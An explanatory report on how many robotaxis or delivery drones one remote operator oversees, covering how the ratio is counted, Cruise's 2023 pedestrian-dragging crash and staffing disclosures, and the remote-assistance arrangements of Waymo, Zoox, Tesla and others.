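# How many robotaxis or drones one remote operator oversees, and what the ratio guarantees

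## What remote operators do and how the ratio is counted

A robotaxi drives itself with nobody at the wheel, and a delivery drone carries a parcel to a customer with no pilot on board. Both depend on people in offices, sometimes on another continent, who advise the machines, watch them or, more rarely, steer them. Companies and regulators often describe this support with an operator-to-machine ratio, written 1:N, meaning one remote operator on duty for every N machines. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, published a ratio in 2023. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published numbers that let readers calculate one, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes limits on the ratio in its permissions for drone flights.

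When a company says that one person covers 20 or 40 machines, the ratio can describe different kinds of work. Some drone pilots roughly divide their attention among all their aircraft, but most robotaxi companies describe an operator who doesn't look at any of the cars until one sends a request.

### Assisting, monitoring and driving

Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car meets roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends the question to an agent, who looks at the camera pictures and answers it. The agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car on a blocked, narrow street uses a private driveway, which Waymo's cars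 normally avoid, to let a truck through.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about remote operators' work, and their replies are the fullest public account of it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human truckers. Waymo's agents also do simpler tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean or whether anyone is still sitting in it.

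Remote monitoring means watching machines continuously to notice when to step in. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes a room that resembles an air traffic control centre, where pilots follow many flights at once across whole service areas. They also watch the weather, other air traffic and any alerts. They have no joystick and no live picture from the drones, which plan and fly their own routes. If a drone sits badly on its charging pad, a local ground worker moves it.

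Remote driving, or teleoperation, means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. Operators usually do this when a car has stopped somewhere awkward and will not move. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, its operators may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at no more than 10 mph. This avoids the wait for a field worker, but operators can still crash at low speed. In July 2025, an operator took over a Tesla that would not go forward and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026).

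Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This comes close to remote driving, though by February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training.

The meaning of N in a 1:N ratio depends on the operator's job. A remote driver controls one car at a time, so the ratio during that work is 1:1, even if the company publishes a different one. A pilot monitoring 20 flights divides attention among 20 aircraft. An assistance agent in a pool isn't assigned particular cars, so 1:20 is the fleet size divided by the number of agents on shift. Agents in different countries may help two cars stopped at the same corner.

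Descriptions of remote staff often blur whether they watch vehicles continuously or only respond to requests. Axios describes Waymo's agents as "overseeing" the fleet in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), while Waymo denies in *Advice, not control* (2026) that they continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. The distinction matters in British terminology for automated vehicles. The standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving to include any watching of the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. Under that wording, a person who watches 20 cars, ready to brake any of them, counts as remotely driving all 20.

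### One request from start to finish

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that monitors the traffic around the car and steers, brakes and accelerates. If it meets the odd cones, it stops, or continues if it can do so safely, and sends a request to a remote operator. Waymo's system also sends requests in ambiguous situations where it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car stops and sends its own plan with the request, so the operator often only has to approve it.

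Software then matches the request with a free agent. At Waymo the agent must be certified for that type of request, so fewer agents may be available for a given problem than are on shift. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, but they cannot connect to a car at will; the company's software assigns it.

The Waymo agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the system has detected, and can rewind to see how the scene arose. Waymo told the senator that a signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and reply, takes seconds on average. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo states that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem itself before a reply arrives. A count of requests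 therefore overstates how often agents influence the driving, though it may be a better guide to how often they are interrupted.

The agent answers that the cones close the right-hand lane. The car's system compares this advice with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or discards it. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. The system's check is central to the companies' argument that bad advice cannot do much harm. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held off from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But the check has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car, relying on incorrect information from an agent, illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

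If no answer comes, or the answer does not free the car, the system is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the state's new rules for driverless vehicles, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car parked at the roadside meets that definition, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can also meet it as worded. Waymo's 2 mph tool exists because cars can stop in traffic lanes.

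Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if "for whatever reason" nobody responds to a request. If that works every time, a shortage of operators delays the company and annoys other road users but does not cause crashes. Markey's office doubts that a vehicle in trouble can always reach a safe stop unaided. Waymo and Motional both send field staff to stopped cars that nobody can free remotely.

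### Who is the driver, and who is the pilot

The law treats robotaxis and drones differently, and this affects what a ratio can mean. The California text defines a "driver" as a human being who drives the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode, so no one is the driver while the automated driving system is operating. A police officer who sees the system break a traffic rule addresses the notice to the manufacturer.

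Under California's rules, the person who answers the question about the cones is a "remote assistant", a separate role from "remote driver". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department reworded both definitions to match SAE J3016, the engineering standard the industry uses, after companies objected to the draft. The state approved the rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Neither definition requires a specific person to be assigned to each car.

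Current US rules require a drone flight to have a remote pilot in command, a certificated person who is legally responsible for the flight. Under the ordinary rules for small drones, that pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time. The default ratio is therefore 1:1, and a company needs the FAA's permission to assign more aircraft to one pilot. The legal definition of a robotaxi's driver sets no default ratio.

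The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would change who is responsible for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

### One workforce, twelve ratios

The ratio depends heavily on how it is counted. Consider a hypothetical company that owns 1,200 robotaxis. On a Tuesday afternoon, 900 are in service, of which 600 are moving and 300 are waiting for passengers. The other 300 are charging or in the workshop.

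Thirty assistance agents are on duty in the remote centre, alongside 10 crash-response staff, who talk to the police and arrange towing. Twenty field workers are out in vans. The company employs 200 remote operators to fill the centre's 40 desks around the clock, seven days a week. The table gives the number of vehicles per person for each way of counting.

| People counted | 1,200 vehicles owned | 900 in service | 600 moving |
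|---|---|---|---|
| 30 assistance agents on duty | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 on duty, with crash response | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 60 on duty, with field staff too | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 200 remote operators employed | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

Every entry is true, so the company could accurately report 1:40 to its investors and 1:3 to a city council. The figure 1:20 appears twice, once because the company counted more people and once because it counted fewer cars, so two companies that both report 1:20 may have little in common.

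The relevant entry depends on why the car needs help. If it has stopped at some cones, 30 assistance agents are available for the 900 cars that might need them, a ratio of 1:30. After a collision, the ratio is 1:90 because only 10 people are trained to respond. Waymo's public figure for agents on duty includes its crash-response team, the Event Response Team, but does not give the team's size.

Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its agents' shifts, which suggests that demand on them also varies considerably by hour. A single published ratio is a snapshot or an average, so agents may be busier than it implies when a passenger gets stuck.

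The table doesn't show how busy operators are, which also depends on how often the cars need help. Suppose one operator oversees 40 cars, a ratio of 1:40. If each car needs one minute of help every two hours, the operator is busy for 20 minutes of each hour. If each car needs a minute every half hour, the cars need 80 minutes of help per hour, more than one person can give. According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often help is requested. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but didn't give a number.

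### Observed, permitted and required ratios

An observed ratio comes from counting people and machines at a given time. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, a ratio of roughly 1:43. Waymo gave both numbers in its letter to Markey but withheld its "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, so the ratios it works with are presumably different from this one. Observed ratios also become outdated. By the end of November, Waymo was recalling its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Dividing the new fleet by the old headcount would give a ratio that may never have been accurate.

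A permitted ratio is the maximum number of vehicles one operator may oversee. For example, an FAA waiver can let each of a named company's pilots fly up to a stated number of drones under listed conditions. The company may stay well below that number, so the waiver doesn't show how many drones its pilots usually handle.

A required ratio is a staffing rule that the law imposes on every company of a certain kind. China is the usual example. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a brief second-hand commentary, reports that regulators there long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road and have since loosened the requirement.

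A limit of three machines per operator and a duty to provide one operator for every three machines can have different effects, even though the ratio is the same. The limit applies to each operator at every moment. A company can meet the staffing duty across its whole fleet, with 100 operators on shift for 300 cars, and still have one operator facing five requests at once while another has none, unless the rule also specifies how to divide the work.

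The companies mostly treat the ratio as a staffing figure that depends on how often the machines need help, and they expect to loosen it as the software improves. Their critics want a minimum number of operators that every company must keep for safety, however good it believes its software to be. In US drone approvals, the ratio is one condition among many, and it applies only to the aircraft, area and procedures that the regulator has examined.

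## What Cruise disclosed after its October 2023 crash

Cruise disclosed its ratio of remote operators to cars in November 2023, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The crash drew public attention to the company's remote staff, although the number on duty that night did not affect what the car did.

### From the impact to the final stop

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at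 18.6 mph.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed these events from the car's recorded data. Cruise (2024) published the analysis in a filing to California's utilities commission, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. By Exponent's timeline, the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and started moving again one twentieth of a second later.

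The software had registered a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Exponent traced the mistake to the last moments before the collision, when the car's laser sensors could detect little more than the woman's raised leg and the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until slipping wheels triggered a fault response. It stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her, with a rear wheel on her legs.

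The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking streets, and the engineer Philip Koopman suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise may have programmed its cars to clear the lane quickly in response. The published, partly redacted investigation gives no reason beyond reaching the minimal risk condition.

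Cruise maintained in its statement on the findings that the car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent, however, calculated that the car could have avoided her entirely if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, though it judged that a human driver probably could not have. A remote operator could not have helped in that time either.

### What the remote staff saw and did

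Contractors in Scottsdale, Arizona, staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...* (Mathews, 2024) describes agents who "monitored" the fleet around the clock from cubicles with three screens each. According to Koopman, however, they intervened only when a car sent a request, and nobody supervised the driving continuously, so this report classes their work as remote assistance.

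After the collision, the car sent the centre a request and a three-second video of the impact, but its software didn't wait for a reply before moving. Koopman (2024) merged the investigators' separate timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and found that the centre had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before the remote connection, in a message that Luu, a software engineer, reproduces in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. In both accounts, the car had already started moving when the first operator connected.

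What the operators understood is less certain. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them about a week later. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond.

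Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, though staff at the centre clearly knew that the car had hit someone. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the centre to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

The centre had recorded a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team in San Francisco graded the crash accordingly at 9:49 pm. The team didn't raise the grade to the most serious level until 11:31 pm. At 3:45 am an engineer who had looked at the centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved again after its first stop, apparently with the woman underneath. Koopman treats this as a failure of coordination. The information had been available in Arizona for six hours, and having more operators on shift would not have got it passed on without a procedure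 for doing so.

### Whether more operators could have prevented the dragging

Under Cruise's arrangements, no number of remote assistants could have kept the car from moving again after it stopped. Even with one idle assistant for every car, the request would have reached Arizona when it did, and the car would still have moved a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A remote monitor who watched only this car continuously, with a button to stop it, might have done better, but that would be a ratio of 1:1. Exponent puts drivers' reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. If the monitor had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, they could perhaps have pressed the button in time to prevent the Cruise car's second movement. Reacting only when the Cruise car hit her would have been too late for that, even with no signal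 delay, and could at best have shortened the dragging. Koopman argues that a safety driver inside the car could have prevented the dragging.

He also proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for a remote operator's confirmation before it moves, which would need no extra staff. That rule would have prevented the dragging whether Cruise had one operator for every car or one for every hundred. The ratio would then have affected how long the car stood in the lane and how soon someone in Arizona could look at the pictures and call for help.

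### How Cruise lost its permit

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their 3 October meeting.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise employees had played, or tried to play, the full video at that meeting and at others the same day. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly. The employees didn't mention the dragging aloud, though more than 100 people at the company knew about it. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". It was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations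 present the evidence as favourably to Cruise as possible.

Cruise then halted its driverless service across the United States. On 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles and sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, a written report that mentioned the dragging, which two earlier reports had left out. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating by January 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

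California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, separately accused Cruise of withholding the facts. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Liedtke (2023), in *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*. Cruise first offered $75,000 and later proposed $112,500. According to Mathews, it also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

### The staffing figures of November 2023

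The figures on remote staff came out in the following weeks, while the cars stood idle. On 3 November, The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and 1.5 operations workers per car. Two people familiar with the operations told the newspaper that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many readers took this to mean that Cruise employed more people to drive its cars remotely than it would have needed behind the wheel.

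Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, answered on the online forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average. He said many sessions ended before a person looked, because the cars often requested help before they were certain they needed it. He added that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed for its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer assistants per car.

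Cruise then told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, that the cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, and that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. Cruise also stressed that its assistants supplied "wayfinding intel" and did not steer the cars, according to *Shocker* in The Truth About Cars.

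Cruise's figure for how often its cars asked for help overlaps with the newspaper's, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what a request meant. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* described the centre as helping "pretty much all the time", which was accurate for the fleet as a whole. With 400 cars on the road and 2–4% of them in a session, assistants would be dealing with 8 to 16 cars at any moment. But any one car would be driving without a session at least 96% of the time.

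The two measures also give a rough length for a session. If a car averaged 10 mph in city traffic, a session would start every 24 to 30 minutes and take up 2–4% of that time, or between half a minute and a little over a minute. That is long enough for a person to look at a scene and suggest a route, but much too long for avoiding a collision.

By Cruise's figure for fast answers, up to one session in 50 had a longer wait. A car with a session every four to five miles could therefore get a slow answer as often as every 200 to 250 miles. Cruise didn't say how long those waits lasted.

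### Reconciling 1.5 workers with one assistant per 15–20 cars

One assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles is 0.05 to 0.07 assistants per vehicle, less than a twentieth of the newspaper's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle. The two figures count different jobs. Vogt wrote that he believed the newspaper's figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. The Scottsdale centre alone housed customer service, an incident team and roadside dispatch, according to Mathews, and other contractors worked on the streets of each city.

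The figures also differ in whether they count people employed or people on shift. Cruise's ratio implies 20 to 27 assistants on duty for 400 cars. Mathews reports that assistants worked ten hours a day, four days a week, and that the centre never closed. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week therefore takes 4.2 people, before allowing for holidays or illness. Keeping that many assistants on duty would take roughly 84 to 112 employees, or 0.21 to 0.28 per vehicle. If the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle applied to the whole fleet and counted everyone employed, about 1.2 or 1.3 workers per vehicle would remain for all the other jobs.

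If Cruise's cars ran around the clock, its ratio of one assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles makes sense only as a count of assistants on duty. The Truth About Cars wrote that Cruise "employs" assistants at that ratio, which could suggest that it counts everyone on the payroll. But then each assistant on shift would have had 63 to 84 cars. Even if each car needed help only 2% of the time, together they would have needed more help than one person can give.

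### How busy the assistants were

Load is the share of operators' time spent handling requests for help. Multiplying the share of time each car spent in a session by the number of cars per assistant gives an estimate of Cruise's average load.

| Cars per assistant | Each car in a session 2% of the time | Each car in a session 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% |

An assistant who is busy 30% of the time has 42 free minutes in each hour, which fits Vogt's description of deliberate overstaffing. At 80%, only 12 minutes remain, scattered through the hour. Cruise published ranges but never said which end of one range went with which end of another, so the public figures don't show whether it was overstaffed.

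The average also doesn't show when the requests came. Vogt said the cars mostly needed help in tight, difficult urban areas, so demand probably varied by place and time of day. Requests can also arrive together, for instance when several cars lose their connection on the same street, as had already happened to Cruise. An assistant who is busy half the time on average may therefore still have several cars waiting at once.

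Time in a session is also an inexact measure of an assistant's work. It overstates the work if many sessions closed before anyone looked at them. It leaves out any notes written afterwards, and the time an assistant needs to understand a new scene after switching from another car, if that happens before the session formally begins. Cruise's assistants also did work that a ratio counting only driverless vehicles leaves out. Mathews reports that they watched the staff who drove some of the company's cars manually, and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or blinked too slowly.

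### What critics made of the figures

In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, suspected that without remote help "all hell would break loose". He acknowledged that the numbers might be better than they looked, since Cruise may have intervened over minor problems. He complained more firmly that no driverless company had disclosed what its operators did or how the cars would perform without them. On this point he cited the safety researcher Missy Cummings, who has argued more broadly for publishing figures on remote operations.

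Marcus's complaint about disclosure is better supported than his suspicion about the driving. A session every four to five miles could mean that a car was about to make a dangerous mistake, or that it requested confirmation before passing a parked lorry. Cruise's reply that assistants only gave directions doesn't settle this, because a car may need directions to avoid an unsafe move. Cruise did not publish a breakdown of requests by type or a record of what the cars would have done if nobody had answered, both of which would help.

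Others read the numbers as a matter of cost. *Robotaxi Economics* (dshr, 2023) calls the economics the devastating part of the New York Times article, worse for the business than the safety problems. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, a blog post introducing a Forbes column, disagrees, arguing that requests for human help a few times an hour are not about safety and do not hurt commercial viability.

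The 1.5 workers per car are weaker evidence about cost than they seem, because a taxi on the road day and night needs about four full-time drivers, by the same arithmetic that gives 4.2 assistants per seat, as well as cleaning and repairs. Cruise may therefore have used less labour per car than a taxi firm running its cars for the same hours. But each Cruise car cost $150,000 to $200,000, according to a person familiar with the operations cited by the newspaper, and General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on the company.

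### The end of the robotaxi business

Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise pushed out nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. The Star (2024) reported the following May that the three executives who took over said they were in no rush to put Cruise's cars back on the road.

Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. That left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing them, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024). Cruise never ran a fleet large enough to test Vogt's prediction that it would need fewer assistants per car as it grew.

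## The companies' case: the vehicle must be safe without the operator

Waymo has run a fleet large enough to test Vogt's prediction. In February 2026 it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty, fewer than half as many agents per vehicle as Cruise reported in 2023. Waymo and its competitors argue that a driverless vehicle has to be safe even when nobody answers its requests for help, so the number of agents on duty affects costs and delays but not the risk of a crash.

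### The ratio as a staffing figure

The companies argue first that a crash can happen too quickly for a remote operator to prevent it. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb may leave a car a second or two to react, while a remote agent needs several seconds to take in the scene and reply. In its letter to Markey, Waymo therefore assigns all emergency braking and swerving to the car and writes that requests for help "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". The Cruise crash supports this point, since no remote assistant could have reacted in time to prevent the impact.

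That leaves remote operators with questions that can wait, such as which lane a set of cones closes. If no answer comes, the car pulls over, and if the answer is bad, the car does not follow it. The passenger loses time and the company may lose a fare, but nobody gets hurt. If a company cut its remote staff too far, customer complaints would reveal the shortage.

On this view, a robotaxi company chooses its ratio much as a call centre does. It estimates how many requests will arrive per hour and how long each will take, decides how long a car may wait, and schedules enough agents to stay within that limit. As the software improves, the cars request help less often and each agent can cover more of them. A law that fixed the ratio would make a company whose cars rarely request help hire as many agents per car as one whose cars request it constantly.

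The companies use the same premise to answer complaints about how far away remote agents work. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate them, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If a car never depends on a quick reply, an extra tenth of a second of delay in the connection across the Pacific matters little.

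The smaller companies told Markey much the same. Aurora and Nuro program their vehicles to reach a safe state on their own, May Mobility's software must validate every remote suggestion before acting on it, and Motional says it does not use remote help "as a failsafe".

Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. It told the senator that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. But agents were on duty throughout those miles, so the record measures the cars and agents together. To find out how the cars would do alone, Waymo would have to withhold the agents' answers, in simulation or on a closed course, and count how often a car ended up somewhere dangerous. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its system works as designed, including by refusing unsafe paths that agents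 suggest, but its letter gives no results for cars that ask for help and get no answer.

The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the companies by comparing the agents to air traffic controllers, because the agents guide the car without steering it. But an air traffic controller's wrong instruction can cause a collision, even though the controller never touches the aircraft's controls. Pilots can also look out of the window and take over by hand. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a study for the US research organisation MITRE, that a driverless car has nobody on board who can do that.

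### Waymo's numbers

Waymo's agents work as a common pool across four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Rudin and colleagues, who collected data at two operations centres, conclude that pooling agents requires fewer staff than assigning each agent particular cars, but provides less active oversight.

In February, Waymo reported that each week its cars drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, which gives the following averages.

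| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the fleet per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
| Vehicle-miles per agent-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | 340 |
| Rides per agent-hour | 400,000 ÷ 11,760 | 34 |
| Vehicles under way per agent, at 15 mph | 340 ÷ 15 | 23 |

The last row assumes an average speed of 15 mph, because the figures Waymo gave don't include one. That speed is a guess for city driving, including stops at traffic lights. It implies that, on average, nearly 1,600 cars, a little over half the fleet, were under way at once. At 10 mph each agent would have had 34 cars under way, and at 20 mph, 17.

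By this count, Waymo's ratio was much closer to Cruise's than 1:43 suggests. Cruise's ratio was one assistant to 15 or 20 "driverless vehicles". If that meant cars on the road, the comparable Waymo figure is about 1:23. Waymo's fleet was more than seven times the size of Cruise's, so these numbers only weakly support Vogt's prediction that large fleets would need far fewer assistants per car.

The 340 miles per agent-hour also limit how often Waymo's cars can need a person's attention. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could handle 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. The true rate must be lower, because cars would be left waiting if agents were never free, but the public figures don't show how much lower. At 1:43, the cars could make one 30-second request every 20 miles, keeping agents busy for eight and a half minutes of each hour, or one every five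 miles, keeping them busy for 34 minutes.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system drives. But the number matters a good deal for the agents' workload, particularly if they have already started looking at the scene when the car cancels the request.

The ratio is easier to interpret as a cost. Human Progress quotes the newsletter Understanding AI, which called 70 agents "a surprisingly small number" with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. If an hour of an agent's time cost $30, remote assistance would cost about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. Halving the staff would save Waymo 44 cents a ride, while a law requiring it to double the staff would add 88 cents, a small part of most taxi fares. At these ratios, cost is a weaker reason to oppose a staffing minimum than it would have been when each car needed its own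 operator.

Fewer people are available for serious incidents. The Event Response Team, which handles crashes, works entirely in the United States, where only about half of Waymo's remote staff are based. If the agents on duty are split between countries in the same proportion, the team has at most 35 people on shift, or at least 86 vehicles per person. Only this team may use the tool that moves a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph.

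### Whether improving software reduces the staff

Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than miles and that its staffing levels will change accordingly. Its fleet has since grown by about half, to the 4,488 vehicles it recalled in November. It plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

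Waymo's February headcount gives only a rough idea of the range of possible ratios for these larger fleets. To keep a ratio of 1:43, Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty for 4,488 cars and about 467 for 20,000. If it kept 70 on duty, the ratio for 20,000 cars would be 1:286. Each agent would then be as busy as in February only if each car needed 85% less help, assuming that each car drove as far as before.

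More recent data suggest that the workload per ride may have moved the other way. In September, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, nearly as many as in the whole country in February. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using the state regulator's figures, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car gets stuck at roadworks as easily as a full one, so the agents' work depends on all the miles, not just the paid ones.

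Expansion also puts the cars on unfamiliar streets. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in 15 US cities that kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. Requests per mile could therefore fall in Phoenix and still rise across the fleet if enough of the new miles were in cities where the software had driven less.

Changing where the cars drive can also change a ratio. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until it paused all freeway driving in November. Without freeways, the average speed drops. If it dropped from 15 to 12 mph, an agent responsible for 340 vehicle miles each hour would have 28 cars under way instead of 23, with no change in staffing or miles.

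Motional offers the most specific evidence of improvement. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance. The cars have probably improved greatly at this task, but the percentages don't show how much the total number of remote interactions changed. The total would have fallen by almost 90% if all other requests had stayed constant, but it could also have stayed the same if those requests had grown more than ninefold.

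### Zoox limits load

Amazon's Zoox calls its remote staff TeleGuidance tacticians. They watch the fleet and, when a car sends a request, assess the scene or suggest a path. Zoox tracks their workload in real time. If they become too busy, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Zoox didn't give Markey a ratio of tacticians to cars or define "too busy".

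Its practice is to limit load, the share of time staff are busy, so the ratio varies. Suppose a company wants its staff busy at most half the time and has 10 people on duty for 200 cars, a ratio of 1:20. On a dry evening, each car needs one minute of help an hour. The staff therefore spend 200 of their 600 available minutes each hour helping cars, a load of 33%. The company could add 100 cars, and run at 1:30, before it reached its limit.

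In heavy rain each car needs two minutes of help an hour, so the same 200 cars produce a load of 67%. The company must either withdraw 50 cars, which brings the ratio to 1:15, or call in four more people. A fixed ratio of 1:20 would leave staff idle on the dry evening and overload them on the wet one.

A limit on load also has weaknesses. The company can't withdraw a car carrying a passenger until the trip ends, and the car may need help before then. Outsiders can check a ratio by counting people and cars, but they have to rely on the company to report the load.

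Zoox treats the matter as one of safety as well as cost. Its letter lists the control of tacticians' workload among the processes that "ensure safety" when they give assistance, shortly before arguing that the cars can operate fully without them. Both statements can be true if a tired or hurried tactician could do harm by giving bad guidance, but then the number of tacticians has some effect on safety. Zoox also operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits TeleGuidance and sets training and reporting requirements, so the regulator has examined the remote staff as part of a larger system.

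### Tesla's operators can take the wheel

Unlike Waymo's and Zoox's operators, Tesla's can drive the car themselves, at up to 10 mph, if every other intervention fails. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection quality and the car's condition. The other interventions include giving advice, rebooting a system and nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards.

Suppose five operators support 100 cars, a ratio of 1:20. If two of them each start driving a car remotely, the other three must cover the remaining 98, a ratio of about 1:33. Waymo's agents are also unavailable while they answer a request, but their exchanges take seconds on average, and freeing a stuck car by driving it remotely probably takes longer. Tesla gave Markey no ratio, and a useful one would have to come with the number of operators Tesla keeps free to drive.

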